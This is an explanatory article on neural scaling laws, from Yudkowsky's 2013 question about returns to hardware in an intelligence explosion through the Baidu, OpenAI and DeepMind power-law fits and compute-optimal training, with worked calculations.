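# Neural scaling laws and the question of how much capability added hardware buys

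## The 2013 question of what more computing power buys

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate how well a neural network predicts to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, which its developers set by running the program on examples instead of writing rules. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at the Chinese search company Baidu and the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained many networks of different sizes and found that prediction error falls along smooth curves as these resources grow. A developer can use such a curve to estimate how well a large network will predict before paying to train it.

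The curves also bear on an older argument about machines that design better machines. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked on early computer designs with Alan Turing, made it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could design one better still. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

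Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next, which Good's argument does not quantify. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) focuses on this quantity. It defines "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as the additional intelligence a system gains when it uses its own cognitive work to improve its hardware, size or algorithms. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had been arguing about the matter for years, most publicly in a long blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. Hanson expected AI to speed up the whole economy, while Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everyone else.

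### The factor k and its three cases

Yudkowsky sorts the possible answers using the multiplication factor k from nuclear engineering. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The factor k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. At k = 0.5, a hundred neutrons lead to fifty, the fifty lead to twenty-five, and the reaction dies out after adding about a hundred in all. When k is above 1, each generation is larger than the one before. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, which went critical in Chicago in December 1942, ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

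The neutron count in Fermi's pile took two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, the pile had a k of 0.9946, so it could not grow without the delayed ones. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The speed of growth depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes as well as on the size of the return. Yudkowsky notes that an investment that pays a hundredfold in one year is far worse than one that pays 0.1% every hour, if the investor can keep reinvesting. The hourly return compounds to more than six-thousandfold over the year. An AI can complete a round faster by rewriting its own code or renting existing chips than by building a chip factory.

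Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and he admits that a single k collapses several independent variables into one. He then describes three cases.

With k below 1 comes the "intelligence fizzle", in which each improvement yields less than the last and self-improvement peters out.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is "intelligence combustion". The world economy, full of intelligent agents who reinvest what they discover, has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, and on this view replacing biological agents with silicon ones changes nothing fundamental. No single AI would matter much next to billions of people. Growth would speed up gradually, perhaps until the economy took between a month and a year to double. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this position to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

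Yudkowsky himself defends the "intelligence explosion" case, in which prompt k is far above 1. Humans have never been able to reinvest the gains from farming, science or computing in larger or faster brains. An AI could make this kind of reinvestment on short timescales, so he expects its growth to be far steeper than any in human history.

### The fizzle argument, with numbers

The fizzle scenario rests on the most definite claim about hardware, that performance on most interesting tasks in computer science grows with the logarithm of computing power, so each equal gain requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. The usual reason is that these tasks involve search, where each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of possibilities, and the easiest solutions are found first. On this premise, an AI that invests an amount w of cognitive work in itself gets a return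 of log(w). Reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), a sequence that converges very quickly.

How quickly is easy to check. Take logarithms to base 2, so that every doubling of work adds one point of performance, and start with 1,024 units of work:

- Without reinvestment: log₂(1,024) = 10 points.
- After one round: log₂(1,024 + 10) = 10.01402 points.
- After two rounds: log₂(1,024 + 10.01402) = 10.01404 points.

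The first round of self-improvement adds about a seventieth of a point. The second adds 0.00002, and each later round adds about 1/700 as much as the one before. Outside investment does better, but a second batch of 1,024 units adds only one point, and getting from 10 points to 20 takes 1,024 times the original work.

The sum inside the brackets is questionable because it adds points of performance to units of work, as if one point were worth one unit. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *New report*, the post that announced an earlier version of the work, asked what units cognitive work comes in. The commenter also pointed out that the series printed there, log(w) + log(log(w)) and so on, breaks down because repeated logarithms eventually turn negative, and the next one is then undefined. The later version corrects this by using the sequence above, but it leaves the question of units open.

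Increasing the amount of work each point is worth does not by itself keep the AI improving. If each point were worth a thousand units of work, the sequence would run 10, 13.43, 13.82, 13.86 and stall there. But if each extra point doubled the speed at which the AI did its next round of work, each round would do twice the work of the last. One more point requires exactly that doubling, so performance would climb by a point per round indefinitely. A logarithm alone therefore cannot establish a fizzle. The outcome also depends on how much each point contributes to the work of improving AI, and measurements that bear on this came only years later.

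In the scenario Yudkowsky attaches to the argument, engineers build AIs as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and they cost more than they earn. Chip progress also stops, because faster chips achieve little more than slow ones and nobody will pay for the next factory. Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length, so the version people usually discuss is largely his own reconstruction of a view he rejects.

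### Where the hardware question appears

All three cases depend partly on the returns to hardware, that is, how much more capability a developer gets from more computing power using the same algorithms. Capability here means what a system can do, as shown by games won, tasks completed or work delivered.

In his fifth section, Yudkowsky sorts open questions by how much the answers matter and how likely anyone is to find them. One question is how valuable smarter researchers are to an AI project, "versus a thousand times as much computing power". He lists it among questions that matter for policy but on which he thought strong data unlikely, or on which his economic method had little to offer. The same list includes how long the world has until general progress produces human-level AI, and what the top warning sign would be that a project was about to take off.

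The question compares the value of more computing power with the value of a brilliant researcher. A precise curve for computing power would not make the researcher's value any clearer, but computing power is the half of the comparison we could conceivably get data on.

In footnote 101, Yudkowsky explains why the answer matters. He wanted the first project to reach an intelligence explosion to be a careful one, with an AI whose goals were safe for humanity, and he thought a large enough research lead might let such a project win. The careful project most needs the smartest researchers if algorithmic advantages are large compared with hardware, but it has more need of the most computers if hardware advantages are large compared with the differences between researchers. Whether a small nonprofit or a government is choosing, the two strategies require different people and very different sums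 of money.

Yudkowsky leaned toward the view that algorithms mattered more than hardware. He wrote that most of the story of AI had always been about software, and he called attempts to predict the arrival of AI from the growth of computing power alone "entirely pointless". But he was less confident than that phrase suggests, and thought he knew "relatively little" about investment in size. He allowed that an AI design might take off merely because someone ran it on vastly more hardware, as a pile of uranium goes critical when workers add more identical bricks. In a footnote he imagined an incautious group, excited by early results, trying a promising design on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. He saw hardly any way to estimate the probability of this.

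### The evidence available in 2013

Three kinds of evidence on hardware appear in the 2013 work, and none of them is a clean measurement of returns to hardware.

The first is the growth of the brain. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans plainly get more than four times the result. Yudkowsky warns against attributing this to size, because most of the difference almost certainly comes from how the brain works. If a fourfold enlargement were enough to turn *Australopithecus*, an early human relative, into a human, humans would have evolved much faster, since organ size changes easily under selection.

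He draws a subtler inference from the human brain's energy use, which is roughly 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with less tissue. If extra thinking is worth little, or extra tissue adds little thinking, the brain should then shrink and free the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so over that period larger brains must have produced more cognition, and more cognition must have led to more surviving offspring. This counts against the strictest fizzle models, in which every equal gain needs a huge multiple of hardware, but it shows only the direction of the effect. Variation among living people adds little evidence, since brain size correlates at about 0.3 with measured IQ, and childhood nutrition or disease could account for some of that.

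The second is the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, that a computer performing a hundred trillion operations per second would match the human brain. He based it on what scientists then knew of the visual cortex. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years ahead of his forecast, and no human-level AI appeared. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could know the threshold. That seems right, but the episode doesn't show how much capability rises with computing power, because a machine that falls short of human ability at one speed can still improve a great deal at a thousand times that speed.

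Chess comes closest to an experiment, because a programmer can keep the program fixed and change only the computer. Exponentially more computing power produces linear gains in how many moves ahead the program can search, and these seem to produce linear gains in Elo rating, a scale on which a fixed gap between two players means a fixed chance of winning. The fizzle argument assumes this pattern. But better algorithms have also greatly improved chess programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of that computing power. A gap of 500 points gives the stronger side an expected score of about 95%.

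However, chess programs of that era searched through moves under rules that people had written, and it was far from obvious that systems that learn would behave the same way. The debate lacked a general-purpose learning system whose size and computing power researchers could vary at will and whose performance they could measure finely. Language models later provided one.

### Networks, tokens and loss

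A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters, and large models have billions or more. The model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Training sets the model's parameters. A training program feeds the model text, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. This first stage, in which the model learns only to predict text, is called pretraining. Developers usually add later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a training program rewards the model for good results on tasks.

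Researchers measure how well a model predicts by testing it on held-out text, which they have kept out of the training data, because a model might do well on its training text by memorizing it.

The score is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. For each token of held-out text, take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, take the natural logarithm, and change the sign. The loss is the average of these values. In symbols, for n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

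loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on", the next three words are "the kitchen floor", and each word is one token. A model gives "the" a probability of 1/2. It then gives "kitchen" 1/8, since a cat can sleep on many things, and "floor" 1/4.

| Next word | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| kitchen | 1/8 | 2.079 |
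| floor | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| Average (the loss) | | 1.386 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If a better model gave "floor" a probability of 1/2 and matched the first on the other two words, its loss would be 1.155 and its perplexity about 3.2. Some researchers report log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

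A lower loss is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0, while one that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so putting probability on a similar token doesn't lower it.

### From chips to training compute

Computing is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas FLOP per second measures how fast the operations are done.

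Four factors produce it: the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the time they run, and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed that they actually deliver. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about ten times Moravec's figure for the brain, though in less precise arithmetic. Run them for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilization:

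10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A thousandfold increase in computation can come from using fifty times as many chips, each ten times as fast, for twice as long.

The same total can also be estimated from the model's size and the amount of training data. Each parameter takes part in about two operations for every token the model processes, and about four more when calculating how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is thus roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a model with 300 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure above.

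Regulators now use both methods. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate of training compute, and the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models include the same two types. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The guidelines also use 10²³ FLOP, the amount typically used to train a model with about a billion parameters, to help decide which models count as general-purpose at all, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. These rules use compute as a proxy for capability, which makes sense only if more compute reliably brings more capability.

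### Three uses for an extra chip

"Returns to hardware" means something different depending on how a developer uses the added chips. In 2013, Yudkowsky asked whether a given amount of computing power would be more useful as additional minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. He informally ranked better design first and additional minds last, with size and speed in between.

The developer can use the chip in a larger training run, which produces a bigger model, a model trained on more text, or both. This use corresponds to Yudkowsky's larger minds and is the one described by the scaling laws of 2017 to 2022.

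The developer can instead run an existing model. More chips allow more copies to work in parallel, or let one copy spend longer on a single problem. Producing a token takes only the two operations per parameter, because the parameters are not adjusted afterwards. With the same amount of computing used to train the 300-billion-parameter model above, the finished model could write about 50 trillion tokens.

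Yudkowsky doubted that adding more people achieves much by itself, and cited a chess match as evidence. In 1999 Kasparov played "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had apparently been reading the team's public discussions during the game, which weakens the example substantially. The limits of large human groups may not apply to AI anyway, because a developer can copy a model exactly, while people cannot copy skills directly from one another.

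Running models for longer has since become a major source of gains. Erben and colleagues report that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer systems use much more computing power when answering. Running and training have also become harder to separate. In self-play, the method used to train the game program AlphaZero, a model learns from games against itself, so most of the training computation consists of running the model.

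Finally, the developer can use the chip for experiments. Researchers test new algorithms by training many small models and comparing them, and a shortage of chips limits how many ideas they can try. This use comes closest to Yudkowsky's better-designed minds, and it connects returns to hardware with returns on cognitive reinvestment, because a better algorithm makes every other chip the developer owns more useful. Yudkowsky gave the example of a $1 million innovation that improves every process by 1%, which is a terrible purchase for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company.

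## Power laws between compute, data, parameters and loss

When a developer spends extra chips on a larger training run, the model's loss tends to fall along a power law. A power law is a formula in which one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed power. For loss, researchers write it as

L = (X₀ / X)^α

L is the loss, and X is the resource the developer increases (compute, training data or parameters). Researchers find the constants X₀ and α by fitting the formula to measurements. The loss falls faster when α, the scaling exponent, is larger.

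If α is 0.05, doubling X multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or about 0.966, so the loss falls by about 3.4%. The percentage is the same whether compute goes from one unit to two or from a million units to two million, because the starting amount cancels when we divide the new loss by the old one.

Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log L = α log X₀ − α log X, the equation of a straight line with slope −α. Researchers therefore plot loss against the resource on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. If the points lie on a straight line, a power law describes them, and researchers can extend the line to estimate the loss of larger models.

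### How a power law differs from a logarithm

The fizzle argument assumes that performance grows with the logarithm of compute. If loss fell logarithmically, each tenfold increase in compute would lower it by the same amount, whereas under a power law each tenfold increase lowers it by the same percentage. The table compares the two for a model whose loss falls from 2.66 to 2.37 with the first tenfold increase.

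| Compute, relative to the start | Loss on a power law (α = 0.05) | Loss on a logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 1.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.84 | −0.23 |

An experiment that spans a factor of a thousand can hardly distinguish a power law from a logarithm, but one that spans a factor of a million easily can. The logarithm also eventually falls below zero, which a loss cannot do.

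In the table, the logarithm falls faster than the power law, so a power law in loss does not necessarily favor added hardware more than a logarithm does. The fizzle argument is about performance, which goes up, and there is more than one way to turn a falling loss into a rising score. If the score is minus the logarithm of the loss, a power law produces exactly the fizzle pattern, with every doubling of compute adding the same number of points. If the score is one divided by the loss, it grows as compute to the power 0.05. This eventually exceeds any logarithm, but the score doubles only when compute grows about a millionfold. The loss curve alone does not show which score better matches what a model can do.

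### Error against data in four fields

Theorists had long expected error to fall as a power law in the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.5 or 1 under simplified conditions. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the exponent for leading models then in use for translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. In each field they shuffled a large training set and drew subsets, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. The work took about 50 years of GPU time.

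For each subset of the training data, the researchers searched for the model size that gave the lowest error on held-out data. This matters because a model of fixed size stops improving once it runs out of capacity. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters leveled off at around 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Joining the best results at each data size gives a much longer straight line than any single model does.

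| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.0656 | about 39,000 times |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.0936 | about 1,600 times |
| German-to-English translation | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | about 220 times |
| Speech recognition | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | about 10 times |
| Image recognition | Share of first guesses wrong | 0.309 | about 9 times |

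The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that each line continues that far. The exponents for text are between one-eighth and one-fifth of the 0.5 that theory suggested. Exponents also depend on how error is measured. The same image models had an exponent of 0.488 when Hestness and colleagues counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the model's top five guesses, so the gap between text and images in the table partly reflects the different measures.

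Better model designs lowered the line but didn't make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues trained three word-prediction networks with different designs, and their exponents matched to within about 1%. For the character models, replacing the standard procedure for adjusting parameters with a newer one called Adam lowered the loss by about 5% and left the slope almost unchanged. Because the line is so shallow, the older procedure would have needed about 1.7 times as much data to match that improvement.

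On the largest subsets, the text models' loss drifted above the line. Hestness and colleagues took this as a sign of poorly chosen training settings and searched for better ones, which closed much of the gap. This is reasonable if the line describes the best loss anyone can reach with a given amount of data. But it is also a weakness in their method, because results that miss the line get more tuning than results that land on it, which makes the line harder to refute. They mention an image-recognition study from the same year in which researchers concluded that accuracy grows with the logarithm of the data. Such disagreement is understandable when the data span only two or three orders of magnitude.

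### Data and model size together

The Baidu curves describe error against data, with the model size chosen to suit. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, fitted a single formula to both quantities:

error = a·n^−α + b·m^−β + c

Here n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is the loss that remains however much of either is added. (The full formula also corrects for runs so small that the model is only guessing.) If the model is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first, and adding data barely reduces the loss. The reverse is true of a huge model trained on little data. Adding one resource therefore has its full effect only while the other is not limiting the model.

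Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the formula on six image collections and three text collections. They cut the training data to as little as 1/64 of its full size and the models to as little as 1/4,096, giving 42 to 49 combinations of data and model size per collection. For WikiText-103, which contains about 100 million words from Wikipedia, the fitted exponents were 0.74 for data and 0.56 for parameters.

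These are far steeper than Baidu's exponents for text, and the floor c explains much of the difference. If the loss falls from 2.0 to 1.75 and the floor is 1.5, the total loss has fallen by an eighth, but the part above the floor has halved. In a formula with a floor, the exponent describes only the part above it, so the same measurements give a larger exponent. Exponents from formulas with and without a floor are therefore not comparable.

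More usefully, the team fitted the formula using only models with up to 1/16 of the full parameter count, trained on up to 1/8 of the data, and then predicted the error of all the larger combinations. On WikiText-103, the predictions differed from the measurements by 0.5% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7%. On ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million labeled photographs, the average difference was 4.5%. Forecasts were poor for some small image collections because the small models there did little better than guessing, so their results revealed little about the slope.

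### Language models at OpenAI

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, covered a far wider range. They worked mostly with the Transformer, a network design that lets the model draw directly on any earlier token in the passage when predicting the next one. Nearly all later large language models use some version of it. Their training data, WebText2, was text from about 20 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their training sets from 22 million tokens to the full 23 billion.

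They found a separate power law for each resource, which applies when the other two are plentiful:

- Parameters: an exponent of 0.076 over six orders of magnitude, so doubling the model's size lowers the loss by about 5%.
- Training data: 0.095 over a little more than two orders of magnitude, or about 6% per doubling.
- Compute: 0.050 over eight orders of magnitude, or 3.4% per doubling.

Compute has the smallest exponent because a developer has to divide it. Ten times the compute could pay for a model ten times as large, for ten times as much text, or for something in between. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best division made the model about five times as large and used only about twice as much text. We can use this to check the exponents against each other. With the unrounded figure of 5.4, the parameter law says that the larger model will have 0.88 times the original loss. The compute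 law gives 0.89. (Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised this division in 2022, and with it the exponents.)

Kaplan and colleagues report several exponents for compute. A fit to the raw results gives 0.057, but they trained all those models with the same batch size (the number of tokens processed between parameter updates), which wastes some compute. Correcting for the waste gives 0.050, which they recommend for predictions. Deriving the exponent from their other fits gives 0.052 or 0.054, depending on the details.

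They also tried other formulas, including a logarithm, but the power law fitted much better. They could test this for model size over six orders of magnitude, a range wide enough to separate the power law clearly from the logarithm.

For a given number of parameters, the shape of the network had little effect on loss. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When the researchers tested the models on books and Wikipedia instead of web pages, the loss was somewhat different but fell with model size at nearly the same rate.

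### Images, video and mathematics

Later in 2020, much of the same team ran similar experiments on other kinds of data in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They trained Transformers to predict images pixel by pixel, video in compressed form, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems. They used about 100 million web images, shrunk to between 8 and 32 pixels on a side, and roughly 100 hours of video.

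In their formula, L = L∞ + (X₀ / X)^α, the constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much the developer scales up, and the second term is the reducible loss.

| Data | Irreducible loss | Exponent for compute | Reducible loss left after 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 27% |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 50% |
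| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 38% |
| Mathematics (harder than the training problems) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 31% |

For the smallest images, models with about a billion parameters came very close to the irreducible loss, and the reducible loss followed a power law almost all the way down. The exponent shrinks as the images become more detailed, so added compute lowers the loss more slowly.

The table omits language because Henighan and colleagues could not find a floor for its loss. Loss showed no clear leveling off even in the largest language models of 2020, so the formula for language has no constant term, and its exponent of 0.048 applies to the total loss. If language does have a floor, as researchers generally expect, the reducible part of its loss is falling faster than that exponent implies.

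They also retrained the 32-pixel models to name the object in a photograph. Larger models kept improving at this along a smooth power law, even at sizes where the loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling.

### The thousandfold question, in units of loss

Kaplan and colleagues' compute exponent answers half of Yudkowsky's 2013 question, the value of a thousandfold increase in computing power, at least in units of loss:

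1,000^−0.05 = 0.708

A thousandfold increase in compute thus lowers a language model's loss by about 29%. The other estimates of the exponent change this only slightly, to 33% with the uncorrected exponent of 0.057 and 28% with 0.048. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

The fitted formula gives a loss of 2.66 for one petaflop-day of training, which is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a thousand petaflop-days it gives 1.88, so the perplexity falls from about 14 to 6.6.

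A shallow curve is also relevant to the value of smarter researchers. If doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, a researcher who lowers it by 3.4% by changing the algorithm has done as much as a doubling of the hardware. Changes that together lowered it by 29% would match the thousandfold increase. The scaling laws don't show how often researchers find such improvements, or how many more of them smarter researchers would find. They do let us convert an algorithmic improvement into an equivalent increase in compute, which nobody could do in 2013.

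### From small runs to GPT-3

Power laws in machine learning predate 2017. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words, using up to a billion words of text, and Hestness and colleagues point out that the results look like a power law. Later work covered a wider range and seriously tested whether a curve fitted to models trained with little compute would predict the results of one trained with much more.

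In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues at OpenAI trained eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. They say they trained so many sizes to test whether the power law would continue. The largest, GPT-3, has more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in the earlier study. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,600 petaflop-days, compared with about 14 petaflop-days for the earlier study's largest model under its standard settings.

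The loss stayed close to the predicted curve through another hundredfold increase in compute. For a run of GPT-3's size, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 1.76. Henighan and colleagues' version, fitted with GPT-3's results included, gives 1.73. The models were trained on different mixtures of text, so the two losses are close partly by luck, but the slope barely changed, from 0.050 to 0.048.

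A developer could thus estimate the loss of a very expensive model from experiments that cost a small fraction as much. No evidence available in 2013, including chess ratings, made such a forecast possible for a system that learns.

### Why the lines might be straight

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their results. They compared them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to its individual molecules. The best-known attempt at an explanation came a year later, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021). It starts from the idea that real data occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most random arrangements of pixels are not photographs, for example, and the variation among real photographs can be described with a set of d numbers, where d is far smaller than the number of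 pixels. A trained network fills in the gaps between its training examples, so its error depends on how far a new input is from the nearest example. Halving that distance takes twice as many examples along a line (d = 1), four times as many on a surface (d = 2), and 1,024 times as many when d = 10. This produces a power law whose exponent is proportional to 1/d, so complicated data have small exponents. The same reasoning applies to parameters, because a larger network can divide the space into smaller pieces. The paper also describes a second kind of power law, with an exponent of 1, which appears when the resource being increased (data or parameters) is already plentiful and the other sets the limit.

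Researchers tested the theory on artificial data, where one network generated the examples, another learned from them, and d could be set directly. The exponents closely matched the predicted 4/d. The relationship was much less clear on real image collections. The exponent of 1 did appear reliably on real data, but developers do not train large models under the conditions that produce it.

Later theoretical work has revised this account but not settled it. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) argues that the two kinds of power law are not separate regimes, because in any run the loss follows the data-dependent exponent in the resource that is the bottleneck and an exponent of 1 in the other. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes at least three competing explanations of the data-dependent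 exponents. Much of the theory also concerns squared error, whereas language models use cross-entropy loss. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still lists why that loss follows a power law as an open question.

### Where the fits could fail

Without an accepted theory, the case for extrapolating a power law rests on how far it has already held and under what conditions. The three OpenAI studies all trained Transformers in much the same way. The Baidu results suggest that other networks follow similar power laws, but over a much shorter range. The most precise exponents for language come from web text, mostly in English, and the image results show that changing the data can change the exponent by a factor of two.

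The fits also hold the algorithms fixed, which is appropriate for measuring returns to hardware. But developers improve their algorithms from one model to the next, so a curve fitted to one year's methods will overstate the loss of the next year's models.

Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out a contradiction in their original laws. Under their best division of compute, the amount of text grows only as compute to the power 0.27. Combined with the data law's exponent of 0.095, this means the available text allows the loss to fall only about as fast as compute to the power −0.03. The compute law has the loss falling faster, with an exponent of −0.05, so beyond some point it predicts a lower loss than the text can support. Kaplan and colleagues put that point at around 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters and a loss of 1.7, give or take a factor of ten. At least one of the laws had to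 stop holding by then. GPT-3, a few months later, was already within a factor of three of that amount of compute.

Henighan and colleagues found the same conflict for images and showed that changing one exponent by 5% moved the crossing point a great deal. Any long extrapolation is similarly sensitive. Exponents of 0.050 and 0.057 give nearly the same loss after compute doubles, but the predicted losses differ by about 9% after it grows a millionfold. Because the curve is so shallow, making up that difference would take several times as much compute.

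*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, includes scaling curves for the Gopher family on a range of texts. The points from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters lie roughly on a straight line, but Gopher itself is noticeably off it. The gap varied with the text. The power law still seemed to hold on a collection of old books, while Gopher was far from the trend on a set of summaries. DeepMind's researchers offered two explanations, that the power law breaks down at this scale or that Gopher had not trained for long enough. The second would mean that DeepMind had divided its compute poorly between the model's size and its training text.

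## Compute-optimal training and the changed exponents

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Both runs use the same chips for the same time but reach different losses. A curve of loss against compute therefore depends on how the developer split the compute between model size and training text, as well as on what the hardware can do.

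Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the best division. They trained more than 400 Transformers at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated in three ways how fast the best model size grows with compute:

- They trained each size of model for several different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.50.
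- They fixed nine budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes. Loss plotted against size forms a valley, and the lowest point marks the best size for that budget. The power was 0.49.
- They fitted one formula to all the runs, which gave 0.46.

Kaplan and colleagues had found that the optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. Under their rule, most of any extra compute goes to a larger model, while under DeepMind's, ten times the compute makes both the model and the training text about three times as large.

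### The formula and the best split

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which in theory is the uncertainty in language itself. Nobody can be sure which word follows "The cat slept on the", however much they have read. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, which is due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β, which is due to its limited training.

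Training compute C is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, choosing the model's size therefore also determines the amount of training text. The best split between the two can be derived in four steps.

1. Solve the budget for the text: D = C/(6N).
2. Suppose the developer makes the model 1% larger and so has to use 1% less text. The size term falls by α percent of itself and the text term rises by β percent of itself.
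3. At the best split these two changes cancel, or else a small shift would still lower the loss. So α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.
4. Substitute for D and solve for N:

N = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)) · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

The best amount of text then grows as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting either result back into its own term of the loss gives the same power, so the whole reducible loss shrinks together:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62 = 0.154. It is smaller than both α and β because model size and text length have to grow together. Halving the reducible loss takes a model 7.7 times as large and 11.9 times as much text, and therefore about 91 times the compute.

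### The thousandfold increase again

A thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by 1,000^−0.154, or 0.35. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, the same increase leaves 71% of the total loss, which makes hardware look far less useful. Most of the difference arises because the first figure is a fraction of the reducible loss, while the second is a fraction of the total loss.

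At one petaflop-day, the DeepMind formula gives a loss of 2.62, of which 1.69 is irreducible and 0.93 reducible. At a thousand petaflop-days, the reducible part is 0.32 and the total is 2.01, or 77% of its former value, which is close to 71%.

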